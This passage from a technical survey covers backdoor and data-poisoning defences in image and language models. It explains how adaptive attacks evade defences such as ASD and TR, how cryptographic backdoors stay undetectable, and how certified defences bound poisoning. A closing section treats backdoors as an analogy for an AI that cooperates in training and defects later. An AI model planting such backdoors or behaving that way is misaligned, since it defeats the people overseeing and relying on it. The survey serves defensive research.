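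ABL was also sensitive to its settings when Gao and colleagues tuned them. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, one value of a setting called $\gamma$ gave an ASR of 1.1%, and the other five gave 100%. Gao and colleagues reported the best result for each attack. A real defender can't choose $\gamma$ this way, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

Wang and colleagues proposed a different warning sign, neurons that behave almost linearly. If a trigger always sets the same pixels to the same values, all images with the trigger lie on a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of possible images. They proved that a backdoor which always works, and which no other trigger activates, corresponds to exactly one such surface. Networks can form flat boundaries because many of their neurons use the function $\max(0,x)$, which is a straight line for positive inputs. Their method, NONE, finds neurons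 whose inputs are almost always positive, removes the images that activate them unusually, resets the neurons and continues training.

Averaged over standard poisoning attacks, the attack success rate was about 55 times lower with NONE than without a defence. The theorem doesn't cover every trigger. WaNet, for example, slightly warps the image instead of setting any pixel to a fixed value. An attack on NONE's central assumption could start with triggers of this kind.

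*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) presents EPIC, which repeatedly drops training examples whose gradients have few close neighbours. The paper argues that adapting an attack to EPIC would be hard, because poison has to imitate the target's gradient to work, and this separates it from the rest of its class. However, Koh and colleagues got past a nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned emails close to one another. An attacker might similarly give many poisoned images nearly identical gradients.

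### An attack on the splitting rule

Gao and colleagues tested their own defence, Adaptively Splitting Dataset (ASD), more directly. ASD divides the training data into a clean pool, which it uses with labels, and a polluted pool, which it uses without them. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class. For the first 60 epochs, ASD gradually adds the images with the lowest loss. For the next 30, the clean pool consists of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. In ASD, a low loss suggests that an image is clean, whereas ABL treats it as suspicious. ASD's network has learned mainly from trustworthy labels, so a false label should produce a high loss.

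Some clean images are simply difficult and have a high loss as well. To distinguish them from poison, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network and trains it for one epoch on all the data with the given labels. Poisoned images share a trigger and a label, so their loss falls quickly, while the loss on difficult clean images falls slowly. For a single small training step of size $\beta$, the fall for example $i$ is about

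$$\beta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_i^{\top}\sum_j\nabla\mathcal{L}_j.$$

The gradients of the poisoned images point in similar directions, so they reinforce each other when summed. ASD moves the images whose loss fell least into the clean pool and discards the temporary copy of the model.

The adaptive attack is designed to make $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$ small for poisoned images, so that their loss also falls slowly. The attacker trains a clean surrogate and optimises a pattern that covers the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 32 out of 255. The formula's term for the gradients of clean images has no effect, because it doesn't depend on the trigger when the surrogate is fixed. Without a defence, the attack reached an ASR of 99.8% while accuracy stayed at 94.8%. ASD reduced the ASR to 1.4%. A second attack moved the average representation of the poisoned images towards that of the target class,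 and ASD reduced its ASR from 99.9% to 1.5%.

This is a fairly good test. The first attack targets ASD's final splitting rule and works on an undefended network. Its 200 steps of 0.001 each are enough to reach the limit on pixel changes. It also defeated ABL, with an ASR above 99% at three of the four trigger strengths tested, so the poison transfers to at least some defended networks.

The surrogate is a weaker point. Gao and colleagues attribute ASD's success to poor transfer from the surrogate, whose gradients can differ greatly from those of a network trained with changing pools. They also trained a surrogate with ASD's semi-supervised loss, which uses both labelled and unlabelled images, and the ASR stayed below 5%. A surrogate trained with the full ASD procedure would be a closer match. Geiping and colleagues did the equivalent for their own defence.

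An attacker could also poison the trusted images. Poisoning four of them raised the attack success rate to 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for a clean-label attack.

### A decoy that absorbs the backdoor

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on how easily networks learn backdoors. Its defence, Trapping and Removing (TR), adds a branch alongside the main network. The branch has only a few layers, so it learns a simple trigger early but has trouble with ordinary images. After training, the defender discards the branch, which should remove the backdoor too. TR doesn't need trusted data.

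During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the two branches. If $E_o$ and $E_h$ are the entropies, or uncertainties, of the main network's and the decoy's predictions, the main network gets the weight

$$w_o=\frac{E_o}{E_o+E_h}.$$

The less certain branch therefore counts for more. If the decoy quickly learns an easy clean image, its entropy drops and the main network can learn the image too. The main network could also learn poisoned images this way, so TR adds four terms to the loss. Two push the branches towards different representations and predictions. The other two keep the decoy on its earlier course and keep each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch.

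Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, TR lowered the average attack success rate from 94.5% to 0.4% and accuracy from 94.5% to 93.4%. In a timing test on a smaller network, it took about 27% longer than normal training. Zhu and colleagues then tried three adaptive attacks, which optimise a separate small change for each poisoned image.

| Aim of the attack | Accuracy / ASR before the defence | Accuracy / ASR with TR |
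|---|---|---|
| Make the network uncertain about poisoned images, so that it learns them slowly | 88.2% / 99.99% | 94.5% / 0% |
| Stop the decoy from learning them | 81.0% / 99.8% in the main branch | 94.2% / 0.01% |
| Make their features resemble those of clean images | 75.6% / 80.8% | 90.0% / 1.9% |

All three attacks target assumptions that TR depends on, and the second directly targets the decoy. But accuracy before the defence was low enough to be a problem. It was 88.2% and 81.0% in the first two attacks, although the same ResNet-18 reached about 94% under other attacks. In the third, it was 75.6% on a smaller network that reached about 90% under other attacks. These figures appear to come from the surrogate that the attacker trains for just ten epochs while optimising the triggers. In the second attack they almost certainly do, since the paper gives separate results for its two branches.

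The victim trains a new network, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the attacks' failure to the triggers transferring poorly between separately trained networks. If they are right, the poison might fail against any new network, with or without TR. Training an undefended network from scratch on the finished poison would show whether it does. In the ASD test, by comparison, the undefended network had normal accuracy.

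The attacks could also search only a small range, because each optimisation took three steps with a step size of 0.001. If a step moves a pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, three steps cover about a tenth of the permitted change of 8/255. The attack could approach the limit only by carrying its changes over between epochs.

Results elsewhere in the paper suggest a simpler attack. Against WaNet, TR's standard two-block decoy gave an ASR of 1.3%, but a one-block decoy gave 82% and a three-block decoy 80%. The smaller decoy failed to capture the complex trigger, while the larger one learned it so confidently that the weighting formula passed the poisoned images to the main network. An attacker who knows the size of the decoy could keep it fixed and vary the complexity of the trigger, which none of the three adaptive attacks did.

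Zhu and colleagues also tested ASD independently, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Like Gao and colleagues, they found that BadNets, Blend and WaNet had low ASRs against it. But two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and PCBA, each reached an ASR of 92%. Neither was designed to evade ASD, yet both did far better than the adaptive attacks its own developers had tried.

Such comparisons have their own bias, because the people who run them want their new defence to win. Zhu and colleagues found that Blend had an attack success rate of 93% against ASD on CIFAR-100, but they gave ASD one trusted image per class, or 0.2% of the data. Gao and colleagues recommend ten per class, and had already found that ASD failed against Blend on CIFAR-10 with only one.

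### The lesson of thirteen broken defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences against test-time attacks. The defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but their tests were incomplete, and Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. They advise attacking the whole defence, or something very close to it, and choosing an objective that improves only when the attack gets closer to success. The result shows that a developer's own adaptive attacks can fail while a better one exists. It doesn't show what share of all self-tested defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen for teaching purposes.

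Their advice applies to ASD and TR. ASD's first attack lowers the gradient on a fixed surrogate, on the assumption that this will slow the fall in loss during a different kind of training. TR's second attack includes the decoy but trains the surrogate without the four extra loss terms, so it is optimised against only part of the defence. In both cases, a low ASR could mean that the attacker optimised the wrong quantity.

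The comparison with test-time attacks is limited because the attackers in the 2020 study could work on the finished model, whereas a poisoner has to commit to the data before the victim's network exists. Poor transfer from a surrogate may therefore be a real obstacle for attackers, and a defence can legitimately exploit it. To measure this obstacle, an experimenter would compare defended and undefended networks trained from scratch on the same poison.

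The transfer setting is closer to test-time conditions because the attacker knows every layer except the last. Training only the last layer is also a much simpler problem, with less randomness for the attacker to predict. Geiping and colleagues report success rates of 0% to 15% for targeted attacks in this setting. These results are therefore stronger evidence than their result for new networks, where the attacks could have failed because of a poor surrogate.

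Some poisoning attacks don't need a surrogate. BadNets works on many networks because its trigger is simple, and the label-specific attack on ABL needed only a different rule for the false labels. Experimenters could try many such rules and triggers before they spend hours optimising poison. Testing each one would still require training a new network, but the attacks would not depend on how well a surrogate predicts the victim's gradients.

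## Altered photographs and artworks against model trainers

Sometimes the person who poisons the data is protecting it, and the model trainer is the opponent. Some people alter their photographs before posting them so that a face-recognition company that copies the pictures can't identify them in later, unaltered ones. The alteration is a clean-label attack, because each photograph still shows the person named in its label, and the company's countermeasures are the defence. Artists can alter their work in a similar way to keep image generators from copying their style.

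### How Fawkes and LowKey work

Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. LowKey, a similar tool with its own website, followed in January 2021.

Large face-recognition systems use a feature extractor $g$, a network that turns each photograph into a representation called an embedding. The system gives a new photograph $x$ the name attached to the stored photograph with the closest embedding:

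$$\hat y(x)=y_{i^\star},\qquad i^\star=\arg\min_i\lVert g(x)-g(x_i)\rVert.$$

Both tools look for a change $\delta$ that people can hardly see but that moves the embedding a long way. In simplified form, they solve

$$\max_{\delta\ \text{small}}\ \sum_k\lVert g_k(x+\delta)-g_k(x)\rVert.$$

Users can't see the company's extractor, so the tools use known extractors $g_k$ as surrogates and rely on the change also working on other extractors. *Oriole* (2021) explains that Fawkes also picks a very different class as its target in advance and moves the photograph's features towards it.

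In a hypothetical example, a camera takes a new picture of Alice. Her altered photographs are at a distance of 10 from the new picture and a stranger's photograph is at 6, so the system returns the stranger's name. If the company also has one unaltered photograph of Alice at a distance of 2 from the new picture, the system identifies her correctly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photograph was enough to defeat the tools.

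### The trainer who studies the tool

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity altered all the pictures the company would collect, and the researchers measured how often the system misidentified that person's other pictures. They averaged the results over 20 people. With a standard extractor called WebFace, the error rate was 55% to 77% for protected users and 8% for unprotected ones.

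The tools are public, so a company can run them on its own photographs. The researchers made altered copies of the pictures of 265 of the celebrities and trained the extractor to give both versions the same name. When they tested it on people outside this group, the error rate for protected users fell to that of the average user. This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attack changes whenever the model does, because the alterations in a copied photograph stay the same.

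The company could also discard altered pictures and keep any unaltered ones. A detector trained on 25 people's pictures found 99.8% of the altered pictures of 20 other people. Detectors were less reliable on pictures altered with a different tool. One trained on Fawkes pictures caught 99.8% of LowKey pictures, but one trained on LowKey pictures caught only 44% of Fawkes pictures.

A tool could try to prevent this by altering each user's pictures in a secret, random way, so that examples from one user would not help the company with another. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered this an open problem. *LowKey* (2021) had warned that specially built systems might get around its tool, and advised users to stay cautious about what they reveal.

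### The trainer who waits

A company can also ignore the tools and switch to a better extractor when one appears. The table shows which tools substantially raised the error rate of extractors whose trainers had not tried to resist them.

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Celeb1M | No | Yes | Yes |
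| VGG-Face, FaceNet and ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
| MagFace (March 2021) | No | No | Yes |
| CLIP, adapted to faces (January 2021) | No | No | No |

Fawkes 0.3 used WebFace as its surrogate and worked on nothing else. Fawkes 1.0 used Celeb1M and caused a 100% error rate on it.

These results don't really test the effect of time, because MagFace and CLIP were both public before Fawkes 1.0 came out, and Fawkes 0.3 failed even on older extractors. They show that the alterations often fail on models that the tools' makers did not target, which will include most future models. The result with CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, also took some skill. Ordinary training on faces raised CLIP's accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey, which the researchers recovered by averaging the weights of the original and retrained models. The averaged model was 92% accurate on unaltered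 pictures and had a 16% error rate against LowKey, so LowKey still roughly doubled the errors. A company that was ignoring the tools might have kept the more accurate version, which had lost most of its resistance.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly in a separate experiment, using ordinary photographs and a test-time attack. They altered images to fool four models available in 2015, which reduced those models' accuracy from 93% to 0%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five. On the same altered images, a model from December 2015 scored 36% and one from October 2020 scored 86%. Accuracy did not rise steadily, as a 2018 model scored 79% and a 2019 model 61%, but the overall trend supports their argument.

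A company might hesitate to adopt a robust extractor that is slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures. It can avoid losing accuracy by running its most accurate extractor first and using the robust one only when the first finds no close match. In the experiments, this combination matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy on unaltered pictures and still resisted both tools.

### Why a published picture cannot be revised

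Let $M_s$ be the set of training methods known in year $s$, and let $\mathrm{Err}(m,a)$ be the error rate on a user's new photographs when the company applies method $m$ to old pictures with alteration $a$. The protection that those old pictures still give in year $s$ is

$$P_s(a)=\min_{m\in M_s}\ \mathrm{Err}(m,a).$$

The set of known methods only grows, so $P_s(a)$ can fall but never rise. The user has to choose $a$ in the year of publication, knowing only the methods that exist then. The formula assumes that the company can tell which method works best, which is realistic when it can test each method on pictures it has altered with the same public tool.

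Updating the tool changes $a$ only for future pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues imagined a user who had altered half of their pictures with Fawkes 0.3 and the other half with Fawkes 1.0. The error rate on Celeb1M was 6%, compared with 100% for a user who had used Fawkes 1.0 throughout. The older alterations did not work against Celeb1M, so the company had plenty of pictures it could match correctly. The researchers concluded that there can be no arms race, since a company that has beaten one version can keep using the pictures from that period. A system trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise them at 30. Most people also have unaltered pictures online from before the first tools existed.

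Someone who plants a backdoor in a scraped dataset and someone who alters their photographs to protect their face must both choose their changes before a model trains on them. The attacker may need only one deployed model to learn the backdoor, but the person protecting their face needs every company's model to fail to recognise them, including models that don't exist yet. Poisoning that works well enough for sabotage can therefore be far too weak to protect privacy.

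The experiments were artificial in some ways. The pictures came from curated datasets, and only one person at a time used a tool, which may have helped the company. But the researchers counted only the system's first guess, whereas police could work from a list of 50 candidates.

### Protecting an artist's style

Glaze, released in March 2023, also came from the University of Chicago and grew out of technology for disrupting face recognition, as TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats* reported. It targets style mimicry, in which a forger trains an existing image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and uses it to make new ones in that style. Generators such as Stable Diffusion first compress a picture into a shorter list of numbers. Glaze changes the picture slightly so that these numbers correspond to a different style, which the generator learns instead.

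Nightshade, from the same team, is designed to damage the model by making it associate a style or subject with something unrelated, such as dogs with cats. The University of Cambridge put the two tools' combined downloads at almost nine million in 2025.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 pictures by each, and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. They did this once without any countermeasure and once with each of four methods for weakening the protection, mostly built from standard image tools. For every artist they generated pictures from ten prompts and showed each one beside a picture from a generator trained on the unprotected originals. Five people judged every pair, in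 separate studies of quality and style. The success rate for one artist is

$$\frac{\text{judgements that prefer the picture made from protected art}}{10\times 5}.$$

A success rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked. The best single method had a median success rate above 40% against all three tools. The rate was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

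A forger can also try all four methods and keep the best picture, and these pictures beat the ones made from unprotected art. But that comparison favours the forger, who gets four attempts against one. If the judges chose at random among five equally good pictures, one of the forger's four would still win 80% of the time.

Glaze lost much of its effect even without a countermeasure. When Hönig and colleagues used a standard training script, judges preferred pictures made from Glazed art to those made from unprotected art in 30% of comparisons. In the Glaze team's evaluation, 6% of imitations from protected art had succeeded and 4% of those from unprotected art had failed. A picture from protected art could win a comparison only if it succeeded or its counterpart failed, so the equivalent rate would be at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed the gap to small differences between their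 script and the Glaze team's, and artists can't control which script a forger uses.

Each study had ten artists and 50 judgements per artist, so the figures for individual artists are rough. The protection varied a lot between artists and worked best for those whose style the generator copied badly even without it. The judges were online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part. The researchers argued that ordinary people's opinions still matter because they are potential buyers.

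### Detection and general-purpose tools

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) applied the adaptive trainer's idea to art. They used the public tools to make protected images, then trained a system on them to recognise and remove the alterations. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no unprotected ones. They also reported that it worked against Glaze and that one model could recognise images from several tools.

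Detection alone defeats only one of the two aims of these tools. A company that discards every Nightshade image protects its model from the poison, but it also stops training on the artist's work, which is what many artists wanted. An artist loses this benefit only if the company can also remove the alteration without spoiling the picture.

By 2026, forgers no longer needed special software to remove these protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested general image-editing models in eight case studies covering six protection schemes, including Mist. The models removed the protection without being adapted to the scheme, and did better than LightShed against Mist. More capable models generally did better, as expected from the argument about waiting.

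Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design alterations that survive their own attack. For two schemes, they built one of their editing models into the process that creates the alterations, but the attack still removed them. These were brief attempts by people who had set out to break the schemes, so better alterations may exist.

### The tool makers' replies

The Glaze team's first dispute was over an earlier removal method called IMPRESS. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS code and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They objected that the evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judges, and that the method had little effect for contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to meet both objections, so the criticism led to a stronger test.

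The Glaze Project then released Glaze 2.1 to resist the attacks in that study. It first tested the update against its own version of the most effective attack. It later added results with the original code, which produced better-looking pictures, so the first test had used a weaker attack. The project maintains that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, but that results vary by artist and style. It has since released version 2.2, which it announced as support for newer graphics cards.

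In early 2021, the makers of Fawkes reported evidence that Microsoft's Azure service had trained against it, and quickly patched the tool, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). Fawkes was still available in early 2026, but was last updated in May 2022. None of these updates can protect pictures that somebody has already copied. Hönig and colleagues made the same point about Glaze 2.1, and warned that people who trust a tool too much may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

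Another reply is that protection can be worthwhile even if it only raises a scraper's costs, which is how Nightshade's makers present their tool. This argument is stronger against bulk scraping than against individual forgers. Running an image-editing model on billions of pictures takes a lot of computing power, so a company might prefer to skip the protected ones or pay for a licence. A forger imitating one artist may need only 18 pictures and can clean them at little cost.

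An advantage of access controls is that their operators can revise them after a picture is published. In September 2026, the art site ArtStation marked all new and existing uploads as unavailable for AI training by default and was working with the internet company Cloudflare to block scrapers, as Creative Bloq's *ArtStation is finally taking action against AI art* reported. If scrapers find a way through, ArtStation can improve its blocking and protect every picture they have not yet copied. The site acknowledges that no system can make public work impossible to scrape. For photographs of faces, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues recommended legislation, which could also restrict how companies use pictures they already hold.

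## Proofs of robustness and of undetectability

Tests of Fawkes and Glaze could cover only the methods their makers knew about, whereas a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has tried. The 2017 bound for filtered data was a step toward such a certificate, but it limits a model's average loss and relies on approximations. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a way to certify individual predictions that also works for deep networks.

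### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) limits how much of the system any one training example can affect. It has four steps:

1. Compute a whole number from each training example with a fixed rule, called a hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.
2. Divide this number by $k$ and use the remainder to put the example into one of $k$ parts.
3. Train a separate model on each part.
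4. Let the $k$ models vote on each new input and return the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label that comes first in the list of classes wins.

Which part an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds or removes one example can't move the others. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples and fix the random numbers used in training, so that training on the same part always produces the same model. One insertion or deletion therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Altering an image counts as two changes, because the original is removed from one part and the altered version may be added to another.

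Suppose the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. At worst, each change moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After $r$ changes the winner is still ahead if

$$n_1-r>n_2+r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}.$$

In a hypothetical case with 250 models, 150 vote "dog", 60 vote "cat" and the other 40 vote for other labels. An attacker who corrupts 44 parts can reduce the lead to 106 votes against 104. With 45 parts, the result is a tie at 105. The certificate therefore covers 45 changes if "dog" comes before "cat" in the list of classes, and 44 otherwise. A budget of 44 changes covers 44 inserted images but only 22 altered ones.

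The defender doesn't need clean data to compute the certificate. The theorem applies to any two datasets that differ by no more than the certified number of changes, so a defender can count the votes of models trained on poisoned data and conclude that clean data would have given the same label. The theorem also applies to any input, including one with a backdoor trigger. But the label that clean data would have given may be wrong.

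### Accuracy and cost

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The median certificate below is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The last column gives the total training time on a single graphics card, calculated as the training time per model times the number of models.

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of one model | Median certificate | Training time |
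|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | None | 5.0 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

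A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so the defender wants many models. But each extra model leaves less data for the others. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each learns from about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time. With 1,000 models, the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images, so there is no median certificate.

The best CIFAR-10 result covers nine changes to a training set of 50,000 images, with 70% accuracy. Undefended networks in the earlier experiments usually exceeded 90%. The Adap-Patch backdoor altered 450 CIFAR-10 images. DPA would count each altered image as two changes, so the total would be 900, a hundred times as many as this certificate covers.

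The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. It would not cover BadNets, which also changes the images.

Certified accuracy is a pessimistic estimate of accuracy under attacks on many inputs at once. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the full budget separately for each test image, whereas a real poisoner has to choose one training set for all of them. The assumption is realistic for an attacker with a single target.

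### How much poison can any defence tolerate?

Finite Aggregation, an extension of DPA presented in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), also takes a majority vote among models trained on different subsets of the data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked how far any such method could go. Suppose that even the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a certain input reliably. The conjecture holds that with a training set of $N$ examples, any defence can tolerate at most

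$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

poisoned examples for that input. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the limit is proportional to $N/n$, with an unspecified constant. The attacker knows how the clean data is distributed and can both insert and remove examples.

In the simplest case, pure memorisation, there are 1,000 unrelated inputs whose labels follow no pattern, and each appears about 50 times in a training set of 50,000 examples. A learner needs roughly 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input. An attacker who relabels the 50 copies of that input controls its prediction, and $N/n$ is also 50. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this case, for matching ready-made clusters to labels, and for classes that follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width. It remains unproven for other tasks.

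If the conjecture is true, DPA is as good as any defence can be, up to a constant factor. A defender with the most efficient learner can split the training set into parts of about $n$ examples and train a model on each. This gives $N/n$ models, and the certificate is then a fixed fraction of $N/n$. The constant factor could still be large, so the conjecture doesn't rule out a defence that certifies 90 changes on CIFAR-10 where DPA certifies nine.

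It does suggest improving DPA by using models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues trained the models on more heavily varied copies of the images. The models then needed only half as many CIFAR-10 images, and between a quarter and a third as many traffic signs, to reach the same accuracy. The training set could therefore be split into more parts, which roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on traffic signs without any loss of accuracy.

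The conjecture also implies that a defence much stronger than DPA must contain a more efficient learner. On CIFAR-10, an earlier nearest-neighbour defence had tolerated far more poison than DPA, but only at low clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used a similar nearest-neighbour method for the models inside DPA, DPA's certificates rose to about the same level.

### Certificates for generated text

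A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If poison changes an early token, it also changes the text on which all later tokens depend, so separate certificates for each token are not enough. Many changes of wording are also harmless. For example, a cleaning tip can begin in many ways, as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certify two properties. An answer is stable if no attack within the budget can change its tokens, and valid if no such attack can make the model give a particular harmful answer. Ghitu and Wicker split the fine-tuning data into parts, fine-tune a copy of the same model on each part, and have the copies vote on each token before generating the next.

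Validity is measured by how many votes an attacker would have to move to make one chosen token win. In the example with 250 models, the runner-up could draw level after 45 changes. A token that started with no votes would need 75 changes, half of the winner's 150 votes. Ruling out one harmful token is therefore easier than ruling out every change.

Their largest test certified an AI agent's choice of software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. The median answer was certified against 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. The maximum is 250, so the copies must have been almost unanimous on at least half of the test prompts. The copies' vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certified choice can still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that poison within the budget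 could not have changed it.

An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when the copies ran one after another on a single graphics card. Running them all in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Ghitu and Wicker also certified models trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. They used 20 copies of each of three models with one to four billion parameters. In the run-off version, the two leading tokens go to a second vote. The table shows the range across the three models.

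| Guarantee | One change | Nine changes |
|---|---|---|
| First token can't change, simple vote | 86–95% of prompts | 10–46% |
| First token can't change, run-off vote | 100% | 42–62% |
| Average length certified as stable, run-off vote | 8.0–8.3 tokens | 0.8–1.3 tokens |
| First token of a harmful answer can't win | 100% | 26–55% |

Even if the attacker can make just one change, the stable part of an answer is only a few words long. The guarantees are stronger if the attacker has to corrupt many answers with the same poison. When Ghitu and Wicker certified batches of prompts together, 93% to 99% of the prompts were guaranteed not to produce the first token of the harmful answer after nine changes. This guarantee covers only the share of prompts that stay safe, so a user doesn't know whether a particular prompt is among them.

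The budget covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model already had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and they might all vote for the attacker's output.

### Backdoors that a buyer cannot find

All these certificates assume that the defender controls training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a customer who outsources it. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm for a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

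One backdoor construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier builds a signature check into the model, and a valid signature hidden in the input activates the backdoor. A customer who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help the customer make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training. The guarantee of undetectability doesn't cover customers who inspect the model's internal parameters.

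Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction is undetectable even to a customer who sees the training data, the finished network and the random numbers used in training. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the network from an honestly trained one. Spectral Signatures and any other efficient detector would therefore fail. The proof covers only certain simple networks that compute random features of the input, and whether suppliers can do the same with other popular training methods is an open question.

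Goldwasser and colleagues warn that without such proofs, research on detection can turn into "cat-and-mouse games". They suggest looking for protection that doesn't depend on detection. A customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the training correctly. This works if the supplier provides only computing power, but is much harder if the customer also relies on the supplier's expertise.

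The customer could also add random noise to each input to drown out the small alteration that activates the backdoor, but would have to know how large that alteration can be. A supplier who expects the noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger alteration, so this defence also has to withstand an adaptive attacker.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. The defender judges a single input when it arrives, and doesn't have to decide whether the model contains a backdoor somewhere. The game has four steps:

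1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. A trigger $x^\star$ is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^\star$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^\star$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

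The defender can read the complete description of the function. The random trigger prevents the attacker from making the honest function look like the backdoored one. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, they could choose an honest function that already had an odd exception there and "insert" the backdoor by removing the exception.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can use a strategy much like DPA. The defender draws a small sample of inputs, records the function's answers, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the original function's answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a sample of 200 inputs contains an altered input at most 20% of the time, so the backdoor doesn't affect most of the new functions.

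The strategy fails if 200 examples are too few to learn the function. Christiano and colleagues measure this with the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. They proved that the best defender wins with probability

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

Reliable defence is possible only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Above that level, the attacker can use a set of $d$ inputs for which every labelling is equally plausible and change one label without leaving anything suspicious.

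A real defender also has limited time. An efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, but some defences, such as one for decision trees, are much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. About one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches any given leaf at depth 20. A backdoor that changes few inputs has to involve a deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, however, at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs reach a depth of 20 or more, so the defender can flag inputs that reach unusually deep leaves.

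No efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of realistic size, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The obfuscated circuit hides the exception at the trigger even from a defender who has both the circuit and the trigger. Someone who knew the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the exception.

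Christiano and colleagues study this game partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training and stops cooperating later. They point out that nothing would choose the trigger at random in that case, which weakens the analogy. But the developers could examine the whole training process, which might make up for the obfuscation.

### Which assumptions separate the results

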